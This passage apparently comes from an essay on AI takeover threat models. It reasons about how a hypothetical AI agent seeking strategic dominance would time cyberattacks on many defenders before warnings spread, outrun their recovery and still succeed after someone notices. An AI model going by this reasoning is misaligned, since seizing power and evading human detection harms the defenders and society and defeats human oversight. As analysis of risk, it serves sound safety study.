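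Timing becomes harder when the aim is strategic dominance. Breaking one network falls far short of controlling everybody, and once people detect the first intrusion, other defenders have a reason to patch, disconnect and share information, whether or not they form an alliance. The agent would have to strike many defenders before the warning spread, and the damage would have to last long enough to matter. A company with tested backups might be running again within days. So the agent would need a fair estimate of how fast news travels among its opponents and how quickly each of them can recover. Averages would help with both, but the agent couldn't use them to predict whether a particular engineer would notice something odd on the night it acted. It would need to be fast enough for that not to matter, or have a plan that still worked after somebody noticed.
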